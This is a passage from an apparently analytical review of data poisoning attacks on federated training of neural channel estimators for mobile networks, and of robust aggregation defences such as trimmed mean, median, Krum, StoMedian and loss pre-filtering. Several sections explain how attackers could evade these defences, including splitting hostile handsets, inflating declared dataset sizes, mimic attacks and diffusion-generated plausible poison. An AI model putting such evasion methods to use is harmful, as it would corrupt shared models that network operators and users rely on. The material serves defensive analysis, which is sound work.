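Fang and colleagues measure three errors as the hostile share grows: the error on the genuine training examples, the error on 200 genuine examples the model has never seen, and the distance between the model's predictions and the attacker's false labels. In an unpoisoned model, the third error is much larger than the other two, because the model predicts the true channel and the false labels are far from it. As the hostile share grows, the predictions move from the true channel towards the false labels.

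In concentrated attacks, the model fits the false labels as well as the genuine ones once about 30% of handsets are hostile in a reversal attack, or 50% in a collusion attack. Fang and colleagues infer that the attack is then "undetectable by the ML model itself".

This inference is correct for a check in which a station scores each report by the shared model's prediction error and discards those with the highest error. False reports have the higher average error before the crossing, but genuine reports do afterward, so the station would then tend to discard honest data.

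But an operator could notice the attack in other ways. The error on the 200 unseen examples rises during the attack, so checking against a set of trusted measurements would reveal it. The surrounded station would also be unusually crowded, and a simple search for duplicates would find colluding handsets unless they added some variation to their CSI.

The curves describe a model that has already trained on false data. A station that checked new reports against the previous round's model could catch many false ones before they did any damage, and Fang and colleagues' own filter works this way. The check becomes less reliable if false data got through in earlier rounds.

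Two groups of examples may have the same average error even though one contains a few huge errors and the other many moderate ones. Genuine and false reports can also overlap heavily before their average errors meet, so an operator is not necessarily safe below that point.

When the attack reverses labels, the crossing is better evidence of how badly the model has failed. Let *a* be the signed distance of a prediction from the mean, and *d* the signed distance of the true value from the mean. The squared error is (*a* − *d*)² against the true label and (*a* + *d*)² against the reversed one, so the two differ by 4*ad*. If the hostile handsets' true channels resemble everyone else's, the two average errors can be equal only when *ad* averages zero. The predictions then no longer rise and fall with the true channel, so the estimator is close to useless.

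An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to stop well short of that point, because users would notice the poor service. In the one-parameter illustration, reversal reaches that point only when half the labels are false. The simulated network reached it with 30% hostile handsets, so it was more fragile than the linear illustration.

### How FedAvg magnifies a concentrated attack

In the earlier example, 200 hostile handsets around one station raised that station's weight under FedAvg from 10% to 28%. The table extends this to other numbers of hostile handsets, again with honest handsets evenly spread and every handset contributing two training examples per round.

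| Hostile handsets | False share of the surrounded station's data | Its weight without topping up | Its weight with topping up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 53% | 19% | 17% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 71% | 28% | 24% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 81% | 37% | 29% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 91% | 55% | 38% |

The last two columns differ because Fang and colleagues require each station to train on at least 200 examples. With 200 hostile handsets around one station, each of the other nine has only 160 examples, so the simulation adds 40 clean ones from the original training set. If these count towards the weights, the surrounded station's share falls from 560 out of 2,000 to 560 out of 2,360.

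In the one-parameter illustration with reversal, 400 of the surrounded station's 560 labels are false, and its fitted slope is −0.43. The other nine stations fit the correct slope of 1. Equal weights of 10% would give a shared slope of 0.86. Weighting stations in proportion to their data gives the surrounded station more weight, which lowers the shared slope to 0.60, or 0.66 with topping up. Without topping up, the squared error is about eight times as large as it would be with equal weights.

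A widespread attack with the same 200 handsets also gives a slope of 0.60, because a fifth of the labels at every station are false. In this simple case, the concentrated attack does as much damage as the widespread one because FedAvg removes the protection that the nine clean stations would provide if all stations had equal weight.

Fang and colleagues go further and call the concentrated attack both cost-efficient and the most damaging. It is certainly easier to arrange, but any additional damage must come from an effect the straight line leaves out. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks is not the same as averaging their predictions, so a badly corrupted network may spoil the combination in ways the straight line does not capture.

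Another possible explanation is the number of adjustments each station makes during training. The stations adjust their parameters after each batch of up to 64 examples, so a station with 560 examples makes nine adjustments in each pass through its data, while one with 200 makes four. After the same number of passes, the surrounded station could have moved much further from the shared model. Fang and colleagues do not test either explanation.

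The arithmetic supports their comparison between a crowd of hostile handsets and a hostile station. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) makes the more general point that poisoned data lead to poisoned updates, so defences against bad updates can also help against bad data. In a concentrated attack, nine of the ten updates are clean, and Fang and colleagues report that robust aggregation handles the tenth well.

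A station under an attacker's control could gain weight without serving many handsets, by overstating the size of its dataset. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that clients usually declare the size of their own datasets, and the aggregator has no effective way to check because the data are private. If nine honest stations declare 200 examples each and a hostile one declares 1,800, the hostile station gets half the total weight. A mobile operator may be better placed to check than most aggregators, because it can compare a station's claim with the number of handsets the station has served.

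## Can the aggregator filter out the poison?

An aggregator cannot see the measurements a station trained on, but it can compare the parameters that different stations send. If one station's parameters lie far from the rest, a robust combining rule can drop them or reduce their weight. This protects the shared model against a concentrated attack. In a widespread attack, the false data push every station's parameters in the same direction, so no station stands out. The false data must then be removed before training starts.

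### Trimmed mean, median and Krum

Suppose nine stations train on clean data and send evenly spaced values from 0.96 to 1.04 for one parameter. Hostile handsets surround a tenth station, which sends −1. Because of all the extra data, FedAvg gives the crowded station a weight of 0.24, as in the earlier example with topping up. The shared value is

$$0.76 \times 1 + 0.24 \times (-1) = 0.52.$$

To compute a trimmed mean, the aggregator sorts the ten values for each parameter, removes the *a* lowest and the *a* highest, and averages the rest. With *a* = 1, it removes −1 and 1.04, and the result is 0.995. The coordinate-wise median instead takes each parameter's middle value, or the average of the middle two, which here is also 0.995. The median counts each station once, however much data it holds, so crowding a station with handsets no longer gives it extra influence.

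Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) show in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that the share of values the trimmed mean removes from each end must be at least the attackers' share of the clients and below one half. The median does not require an estimate of the attackers' share, but honest clients must still be in the majority.

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on images of handwritten digits divided among 40 machines. On two of the machines they replaced every label *y* with 9 − *y*, much like the reversal attack on CSI. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

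The mathematical guarantee for the median doesn't cover the simulated channel estimator. It holds only if the attackers' share, plus a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to clients, stays below one half. With ten stations as clients and about 5,600 parameters, that term alone is far above one half. The evidence that the median works in this setting therefore comes from simulation.

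Krum compares whole updates instead of one parameter at a time. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) first considered a simpler rule, which chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two cooperating attackers can defeat this rule. One sends an extreme update that drags the average far from the honest group, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest total.

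Krum avoids this by leaving out distant updates:

1. The aggregator chooses *f*, the number of hostile stations it wants to tolerate among *n*.
2. For each station, it adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other stations.
3. It adopts the parameters of the station with the lowest total.

In the illustration with *f* = 1, the station that sent −1 scores about 28. The stations that sent 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 tie at 0.0044, and Krum breaks the tie by station number.

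Blanchard and colleagues require 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which allows three hostile stations out of ten. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a version that counts one more neighbour and needs only *f* < *n*/2, which allows four. The original proof also assumes that honest updates follow the same distribution and lie close to the true gradient. With one hostile station in ten, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best parameters, so this condition can fail late in training.

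The table compares the rules in the illustration. Its last column describes an attack that reverses a fifth of the labels at every station, which gave a value of 0.6 in the one-parameter model.

| Rule | Most hostile stations out of ten | Result if one station sends −1 | Result if every station sends 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean | Four, if *a* = 4 | About 1 | 0.6 |
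| Median | Four | About 1 | 0.6 |
| Krum (original) | Three | About 1 | 0.6 |

No rule that only compares the ten values can repair the last column, because nothing in them indicates that the correct value is 1.

Krum also discards the work of nine stations in every round. Multi-Krum discards less because it averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Engineers have long preferred Multi-Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure the worst-case squared distance between the combined result and the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates. When one station in ten is hostile, this ratio is at most 2.6 for Multi-Krum and 6.6 for Krum by their formulas, and no rule can guarantee a ratio below 0.125.

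### How many hostile stations should the aggregator allow for?

An attacker with 200 of 1,000 handsets could split them between two stations instead of gathering them all around one. Each of the two stations would then have 100 hostile handsets and 80 honest ones, so 56% of its data would be false. An aggregator that trims only one value from each end would leave in one of the two bad updates. If both stations send −1 and the other eight send 1, the trimmed mean with equal weights is 0.75. If the attacker has captured the two stations themselves and both send −100, the trimmed mean is about −11.6.

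Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that underestimating the number of hostile clients can make the error arbitrarily large. Overestimating it also has a cost. If *f* clients are hostile and the aggregator allows for $\hat{f}$, with $\hat{f} \ge f$, the worst-case squared error relative to the honest spread is at least

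$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n-f-\hat{f}}.$$

With one hostile station in ten, this limit is 0.125 if the aggregator allows for one hostile station and 0.8 if it allows for four. An operator that prepares for more attackers therefore gets a weaker guarantee when there are few.

The median doesn't require an estimate of how many stations are hostile, but in effect it always allows for almost half of them to be. For ten honest stations, results collected by Chen, Zhang and Huang give a worst-case ratio of 0.67 for the median and 0.11 for a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end. These results are theorems about federated learning in general and aren't based on radio data, but they fit what happened when Fang and colleagues trained a channel estimator without any attack.

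### FedBE and StoMedian

Fang and colleagues designed the StoMedian rule to resist bad updates without discarding so much honest work. It builds on FedBE, a method Chen and Chao published in 2021.

In FedBE, as *Bayesian Federated Learning* (2023) describes it, the aggregator fits a probability distribution to the clients' parameters and draws several plausible models from it. It runs these models on unlabelled data and treats their combined predictions as labels. The aggregator then trains one shared model to imitate the average prediction, according to *The Internet of Federated Things (IoFT)* (2021). For a channel estimator, the unlabelled data could be received pilots without the matching CSI.

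FedBE was not designed as a defence. The version that Fang and colleagues describe centres the distribution on the FedAvg result, with each client weighted by how much data it has. In the illustration, the aggregator would draw values around 0.52 with a standard deviation of about 0.85. For a straight-line model, averaging the predictions from many draws gives about 0.52 again.

StoMedian replaces this centre with a median and uses the distribution to weight the stations:

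1. The aggregator takes logarithms to magnify differences between small parameters. A positive parameter *w* becomes −log *w*, and a negative one becomes log |*w*|. A tiny constant prevents the logarithm of zero.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the stations' transformed values.
3. It gives each station a weight that falls as its transformed value *v* moves away from the median, and multiplies this by the size *l* of the station's dataset:

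$$\text{weight} \propto l \exp\left(-\frac{(v-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

4. It averages the original parameters, without the logarithms, using these weights.

Suppose nine stations send 0.1, which is transformed to 2.3, and the surrounded station sends −0.1, which is transformed to −2.3. The exponential cuts the surrounded station's weight from 24% to about 0.1%, so the shared value is 0.0998, compared with 0.052 under FedAvg. Honest stations near the median keep nearly all their influence, which is the advantage over taking the median alone.

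However, the logarithm also distorts the differences between parameters. Parameters of 0.001 and −0.001 have almost the same effect in a neural network, but StoMedian turns them into 6.9 and −6.9, while it turns both 1 and −1 into roughly zero. In the first illustration, StoMedian would therefore give full weight to the station that sent −1 and reduce the weight of honest stations that sent 0.96 or 1.04. The result would be about 0.34, worse than FedAvg's 0.52. Fang and colleagues chose the transformation because neural-network parameters usually lie close to zero, so values near 1 should be uncommon.

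An attacker who controls a station and can send any number could also exploit the small remaining weight. In the example with values of 0.1, sending about −82 could cancel the parameter. Poisoned training data are unlikely to produce such an extreme value.

### What happened in the simulated network

Fang and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedBE, the median and StoMedian over 20 rounds in the same simulated network, and measured the error on unseen genuine examples. In the attack runs, 20% of the handsets were hostile and used reversal. The comparison did not include the trimmed mean or Krum.

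Without an attack, the median converged worst. FedBE and StoMedian improved much faster than FedAvg in the early rounds, which Fang and colleagues attribute to better control of differences between the stations' models. All three later reached similar errors, with FedBE's slightly lower than StoMedian's.

The ranking changed when the hostile handsets gathered around one station. FedAvg had no resistance, FedBE had little, and the median and StoMedian resisted about equally well. StoMedian therefore protects no better than the median, but it trains better when nobody attacks. Fang and colleagues also mention that Campos and colleagues proposed alternating between FedAvg and a robust rule to try to recover the performance lost when nobody attacks.

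All four rules failed to stop the widespread attack, as expected from the illustration. Robust aggregation needs a majority of good updates, but when a fifth of the data at every station is false, every station's update is corrupted.

These results also depend on the stations having similar data. Fang and colleagues warn that when local data differ greatly, StoMedian may filter out most of the honest parameters and converge no better than the median.

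### Removing suspicious data before training

To counter widespread attacks, Fang and colleagues add a filter called local loss pre-filtering at each small station. The station runs the current shared model on every stored pair of pilots and CSI and records the squared error, or loss. False reports should have a high loss. The station replaces each suspicious example with a copy of a randomly chosen trusted one, then trains as usual.

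The filter converts each loss *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\Phi(x)=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{k_\sigma\mu}{\sqrt{2}}(x-\mu)\right).$$

Here *μ* is the centre of the losses, and erf is the error function, which gives the formula the S shape of a cumulative bell curve. Fang and colleagues set *k*<sub>σ</sub> to 0.6 after examining 300 random examples on a model they had already trained. The filter should reject examples that score above the threshold of 0.95. If the curve fits well, the filter will also reject about one genuine example in twenty.

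Fang and colleagues tested the filter together with StoMedian, with 20% of handsets hostile and spread over all the stations. Whether the attackers used outdated CSI, collusion or reversal, the error was close to that of a comparison run on clean data with a fifth of the genuine examples removed. It did not match the better of two such comparison runs, which they attribute to the filter's unavoidable mistakes. This combination is the only defence in their paper that worked against a widespread attack.

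The published description contradicts itself in ways that would matter to anyone trying to reproduce the result. The formula section defines *μ* as the sum of all the losses, while the algorithm uses their median. The sum cannot work because no single loss can exceed it, so every score would be at most 0.5 and the filter would never reject anything. The algorithm also places examples that score above 0.95 in the trusted set, which would keep the suspicious data and discard the rest. That is probably a misprint, since the reported results would make little sense otherwise.

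Even with the median, the formula behaves strangely. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a loss of

$$x = \mu + \frac{2.74}{\mu}.$$

If the median loss is 1, the filter rejects losses above about 3.7. If training reduces the median to 0.1, the cutoff rises to about 27.5, so the filter becomes more lenient as the model improves. The formula may have suited the pretrained model's losses but not those in later rounds. A spread proportional to the median would be more natural. With a standard deviation of 0.6*μ*, the filter would reject losses above about twice the median at every stage.

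The filter also needs a sound starting model, which the clean pretraining provides. Once the error curves have crossed, the filter will tend to reject genuine reports instead of poisoned ones.

The filter can also reject valid examples when conditions change, even though learning such changes is the main reason to keep training the estimator. Suppose heavy rain or a new building alters a tenth of the channels around a station. The old model predicts these channels badly, so the filter replaces the new examples with copies of familiar ones. The model never learns the new conditions, and the filter rejects similar examples in the next round.

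Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove new features. They suggest also considering how trustworthy each handset has been in the past, but did not test this. The filter might then accept unusual reports from reliable handsets, although an attacker could behave honestly for a while to build up trust.

The filter and StoMedian partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. When 71% of a surrounded station's data are false, the median loss comes from a false report, so the filter lets much of the false data through. StoMedian can then reduce that station's weight. When 20% of the data are false at every station, StoMedian doesn't help, but the filter can use the clean majority.

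An attacker with more handsets could defeat both defences. It would need just over 375 of the 1,000 handsets, gathered around six of the ten stations, to put false data in the majority at those six. The filters there would then have a false reference point, and StoMedian would take its median from mostly poisoned stations. Fang and colleagues tested their defences only with 20% of handsets hostile, which is enough for a false majority at two stations.

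A trusted dataset at the aggregator could remove the need for most clients to be honest. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep a small set of checked examples at the server, use it to calculate a trusted direction for each round, and pull the clients' updates towards that direction. Their experiments used images. A mobile operator could try the same approach with channel measurements from its own test equipment, but would have to update them as conditions change.

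### False data made to look plausible

Reversal can produce a large loss, which makes it easier to detect. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model to generate false examples that resemble a client's real data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in many small steps.

The attacker trains this generator on the hostile client's own data, then adds a disturbance called a poisoning vector. The generator also uses fewer, larger steps, with 20 in most of the experiments compared with about 1,000 in a standard diffusion model. The resulting images keep the main features of the originals but contain harmful noise. Each image keeps the label of a real one, and the client trains on the poisoned set as usual.

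An earlier attack by some of the same researchers used a generative adversarial network, which trains one neural network to produce examples that another cannot tell from real ones. The examples it produced were too alike, which made the hostile clients' updates unusually similar. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that looks for this similarity. The diffusion attack produces more varied examples, and the consistency check largely failed to detect it in the *PCDM* experiments.

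*PCDM* simulates 100 clients, of which 20 take part in each of 200 rounds. The table gives the final model's accuracy on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. LASA is a recent defence that filters each layer of the neural network separately.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% hostile | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
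| FedAvg | 90.25% | 84.73% | 65.99% | 55.26% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.51% | 82.79% | 52.66% | 50.68% |
| LASA | 91.95% | 85.84% | 63.96% | 61.15% |

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack is a substantial threat to all the defences they tested. Multi-Krum seems to have a different problem. The attack lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, but it was already almost seven points less accurate than FedAvg before the attack. Even with 30% of clients hostile, undefended FedAvg was more accurate than Multi-Krum on both datasets, so using Multi-Krum reduced accuracy more than the attack did. LASA did better, especially on CIFAR-100, where it lost less than three points while FedAvg lost almost eleven.

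None of this involved radio channels. The paper calls one of its datasets, VRAI, "wireless-specific", but it consists of vehicle photographs that the model sorts into seven types. It is not known whether an attacker could generate equally plausible CSI. Producing 3,000 false CIFAR-10 images took about three and a half minutes on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor, so a handset would probably need outside help. The paper suggests training the generator on a server and then sending it to hostile devices.

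### Changing participants by their traffic behaviour

A moving target defence keeps changing a system so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by changing which devices take part in each round. The defence looks for signs that someone is taking over a device, instead of waiting for suspicious parameters to arrive.

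A neural network uses the traffic reaching each device to estimate the probability that the device will send a poisoned model in the next round. A second program learns by trial and error which devices to include, balancing accuracy against speed. It receives no reward if it includes a device whose estimated probability is 75% or more.

The simulation has ten devices in moving vehicles and two base stations that combine the devices' models. The shared model detects floods of malicious internet traffic. In each training run, the attacker takes over two to four devices. Without an attack, accuracy reached 92% by the fifth round. When compromised devices sent parameters aimed at −10 times the shared model's, accuracy fell to 5%. Excluding two random devices in each round raised accuracy to as much as 57%, and choosing participants by their traffic raised it to 88%.

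Kianpisheh and colleagues report that the complete system excluded 92% to 96% of the malicious models, even though its predictor missed 27% of attacks and raised false alarms on 24% of harmless traffic. The program that selects participants may have removed some devices the predictor missed, but the paper does not separate the two effects.

The experiment used recorded internet traffic for both the learning task and the takeovers. Its radio model only calculates how fast the devices can transmit, so the experiment provides little evidence about channel estimation. The defence would also miss the attackers that Fang and colleagues consider most likely. These attackers own their handsets, so they can report false CSI without breaking into a device, and the small station that stores the report may receive no unusual traffic. Traffic analysis is better suited to detecting an intruder trying to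 capture the station itself.

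## Why do limited coverage and similar local data matter?

Median-based rules such as StoMedian protect a shared channel estimator only if honest stations send similar parameters. Fang and colleagues expect small base stations to do so because each covers a confined area. But they also say colluding handsets can do damage because each station's data has little variety. Small cells therefore seem to both hinder and help the attacker.

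The less varied the data within a cell, the more easily false samples can steer that station's model. The resulting update stands out more when the cells are similar to one another. If ten small stations were in identical office corridors, an attacker could easily corrupt one of them, but the aggregator would probably detect it. If they were instead in places as different as a tunnel, a stadium and a shopping centre, each would be just as easy to corrupt, and the aggregator would find it much harder to identify the corrupted one.

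### Variety within a cell

In the one-parameter illustration, the true relation is *y* = *x*, and the inputs so far varied symmetrically around zero. Suppose instead that every input at a station is close to 1, as it might be if all the handsets stood in the same spot. The genuine labels are then also close to 1. If colluding handsets set 20% of the labels to −4, the model sees nearly the same input every time and can do no better than return the average label:

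$$w \approx 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0.$$

The slope falls from 1 to 0, and the estimator returns roughly zero for everyone. With varied inputs, the same false labels would have lowered the slope only to 0.8.

Reversal has the opposite pattern if the attacker reflects each label about the station's own mean label, *m*. The labels and their mean are close to 1, so the false label 2*m* − *y* is almost the same as the true label *y*. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, reversing a fifth of the labels lowers the slope only from 1 to 0.999.

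For inputs with a mean of *m* and a mean square of 1, the slope is 1 − *r* + *rcm* if the attacker sets a share *r* of the labels to *c*. If the attacker instead reverses that share about the station's mean, the slope is 1 − 2*r*(1 − *m*²). The table uses *r* = 0.2 and *c* = −4.

| Inputs at the station | Slope after collusion | Slope after reversal about the station's mean | Slope after reversal about zero |
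|---|---|---|---|
| Varied (*m* = 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In between (*m* = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Nearly identical (*m* = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The last column matters because Fang and colleagues write only that the attacker reverses each value "regarding the mean". This could be the mean of all the station's reports or of the values within a single report. A report covers hundreds of subcarriers, and if the channel's phase turns through several full cycles across them, the values average out near zero. Reversal then flips almost every sign and does the same harm in any cell. Their claim that reversal works however varied the data are is therefore plausible if the mean is near zero, but wrong if it is the mean of all the station's reports in a narrow cell.

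The illustration exaggerates how much variety protects against collusion. If the straight line could also shift up or down, as a neural network's outputs can, collusion at −4 would cause a squared error equal to 68% of the average of *x*² when inputs are varied, compared with 100% in the narrow cell. Variety would still help, but not much against such an extreme label.

The simulated stations also probably did not have narrow data. By default, the program that generated the data draws every example at every station as a new random channel from the same wide ranges. Each station then has only about 200 examples, but they cover many kinds of channel. Chance alone would move a station's average input away from zero by about 7% of the typical input size. Under the collusion in the table, that changes the station's slope by about 0.06, upwards at some stations and downwards at others, so the changes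 nearly cancel when averaged across stations.

Something else may therefore explain why collusion did so much more damage in federated training than in central training. Each station trains on its data 100 times per round, and a neural network might memorise false labels more easily among 200 examples than among 2,000. Testing the effect of coverage would require stations that each have data from only a few kinds of channel.

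### Similarity between cells

When nine honest stations sent values between 0.96 and 1.04, a poisoned value of −1 was conspicuous. Suppose their surroundings differ so much that they instead send

−1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.8.

The honest stations' average is still 1, and the poisoned station still sends −1. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end now discards the honest values −1.2 and 2.8 and keeps the poisoned one. The result is 0.8, the same as an equally weighted average of all the values. The median is 0.85. Trimming therefore excludes two honest stations without reducing the poisoned station's effect on the average, and the handsets around those two stations get a shared model that does not reflect their conditions.

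Robust aggregation rules can distort the result even when nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of clients each hold the value −1 or +1, and one group has one more member than the other. The true average is close to zero, but the median and Krum return the larger group's value.

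The same problem appeared when training on handwritten digits, with 20 clients and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mix of digits, the median reached 97.7% accuracy. When the mix differed between clients, accuracy fell to 80.4% because the model learned only the common digits. Plain averaging stayed at about 98.8% in both cases.

An attacker can exploit such differences without sending unusual values. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a mimic attack, in which every hostile client copies the update of the same honest client, giving that client's data too much influence. When five of 25 clients were hostile and the clients' data were dissimilar, accuracy was 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, compared with 92.7% with plain averaging. When the data were similar, both robust rules stayed above 90%. In a mobile network, the attacker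 would need to see another station's parameters, which hostile handsets normally cannot do.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the aggregator splits the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which vary less than the original updates. With groups of two, accuracy using the median rose from 80.4% to 95.6% without an attack and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack.

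Bucketing also lets one bad update corrupt the average of its whole group. If ten stations are grouped into five pairs, three hostile stations in different pairs would corrupt a majority of the averages. *Fixing by Mixing* adds that an unlucky random grouping may not reduce the differences between updates at all, and that hostile clients could do most of their damage in those rounds. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it, so the result doesn't depend on a random grouping.

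### The error that no combining rule can remove

Suppose nine stations send 1, a tenth sends −1, and we know that at most one station is hostile. If the tenth station is honest, the correct answer is the average of all ten, 0.8. If it is hostile, the correct answer is the average of the other nine, 1. The aggregator receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them.

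Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how far honest clients differ with a bound *ζ*² on the spread of their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j\in H}\left\|\nabla \ell_j(\mathbf{w})-\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})\right\|^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{w}.$$

Here *H* is the set of honest clients, *ℓ*<sub>j</sub> is the loss of client *j*, and *ℓ* is the average loss of the honest clients. If all honest clients would adjust the model in the same way, *ζ*² can be zero.

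The theorem assumes that a share *δ* of the clients may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything. It also assumes that the honest clients' losses are smooth (their gradients change at a limited rate) and strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least *μ*). For any training algorithm, some set of such losses makes the expected final loss exceed the best possible value by at least a constant times *δζ*²/*μ*, however many rounds of training are run.

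A neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not predict the error of a particular channel estimator. But it does show that no combining rule can guarantee the best shared model for every degree of difference among honest stations.

The measure *ζ*² has a serious limitation for channel estimation, which usually minimises squared error. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that a fixed bound on the gradient differences may not exist for squared error. In their example, one client has an input of 1 and another has an input of 0. The gradients are *w* and 0, so the difference grows without limit as *w* grows. They therefore allow the spread to increase with the overall gradient:

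$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j\in H}\left\|\nabla \ell_j(\mathbf{w})-\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})\right\|^2 \le G^2+B^2\left\|\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})\right\|^2.$$

The *G*² term covers disagreement that remains even at the best shared model. The *B*² term covers disagreement that is larger when the model is far from its best parameters and vanishes when it reaches them.

For *f* hostile clients out of *n*, with *f* between zero and *n*/2, Allouah and colleagues assume that *G* is positive and that the average honest loss is smooth and strongly convex. They prove that an algorithm can guarantee a limited error *ε* only if

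$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}, \qquad \text{and then} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

If *B* is zero, the first condition is the familiar requirement that fewer than half of the clients are hostile. As *B* grows, the tolerable number falls:

| *B*² | Share of hostile stations must be below | Most hostile stations out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Four |
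| 1 | 33% | Three |
| 2 | 25% | Two |
| 8 | 10% | None |

The minimum error also rises before the limit is reached. With two hostile stations out of ten, it is three times as large at *B*² = 2 as at *B*² = 0.

Differences in signal strength alone can lower the limit. Suppose half of the stations receive signals three times as strong as the other half do, and all have almost the same best slope. In the one-parameter illustration, *B*² is then 0.64, and the limit falls from 50% to 38%. An operator could avoid this by scaling the inputs to the same average power before training, but that would not remove differences in the paths.

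Allouah and colleagues also tested extreme differences in local data by giving each of ten honest clients images of only one handwritten digit. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and a related rule. Every combination failed once more than a quarter of all clients were hostile.

One model may suit every honest station if it has enough parameters to fit all their data. *G* can then be zero, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can still reach an optimum as long as *B* and the share of attackers are small enough.

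A channel estimator may only partly meet this condition. If every subcarrier carries a strong pilot, dividing the received signal by the pilot works in any street, so one model could suit all the stations. When pilots are weak or sparse, the best guess about the missing information depends on which channels are common locally, so a neural network may learn different patterns at different stations.

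### When plain averaging is safer

These limits cover the case where hostile clients can send anything. Hostile handsets around an honest station can do less, because the station still trains normally on the data they report. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this weaker attack, in which some clients have falsely labeled data but otherwise follow the rules.

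It has been proved that when honest clients differ enough, no aggregation rule can improve on the plain average by more than a constant factor. The error bound for the trimmed mean grows without limit as the share of poisoned clients approaches one half, but the bound for the plain average does not. This is because false labels can shift a client's gradient by only a limited amount. If honest clients' gradients already differ by that much, a robust rule loses about as much by misjudging honest clients as it gains by suppressing the poisoned ones.

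Peng and colleagues compared plain averaging with robust rules on handwritten digits and small photographs, using ten clients, one of which had false labels. Plain averaging was the most accurate when each client had only one class of image. When all clients had similar data, plain averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in one of the digit tests, and the robust rules are the better choice in that case.

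Two of their assumptions fail in the simulated radio network. They assume that every client has the same number of examples, but a crowded station has more, and FedAvg gives it extra weight. Their proof that false labels do limited damage applies to a type of classifier with bounded gradients, but with squared error, a large enough false label can make the gradient arbitrarily large. An operator who wanted to rely on plain averaging would therefore need to weight stations equally or cap their weights, and also reject physically impossible channel values.

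### How different are neighbouring cells?

Fang and colleagues consider it unlikely that local data differ strongly between small stations, because each station covers a limited area and their surroundings are probably similar. They did not test the case where the data do differ strongly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues disagree, calling non-IID data "a more typical case in wireless scenarios".

The two groups are considering different data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues study energy saving and point to differences in user behaviour, the number of devices and traffic arrivals. Two stations on the same street could have very similar channels but very different demand if one is beside a school and the other beside a nightclub. Both groups could therefore be right, Fang and colleagues about channels and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues about traffic.

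However, limited coverage is a weak reason to expect similar data across cells. For a fixed area and population of handsets, the total variance of any channel measurement is the average variance within cells plus the variance between the cells' means. Dividing the area into smaller cells does not change this total, so if the average variance within cells falls, the variance between their means must rise by the same amount. For example, a macro station might cover streets, offices and a park, while each small station covers only one of them. Data can vary little within each small cell and also be similar across cells only if the whole area is fairly uniform.

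Some neighbouring base stations seem to have similar channels. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 stations along a main street using ray tracing, which calculates how signals travel around modelled buildings. Each station learned to use a channel estimate at a lower frequency to choose one of 64 millimetre-wave beams. The channel estimates had roughly the same distribution at all but one station.

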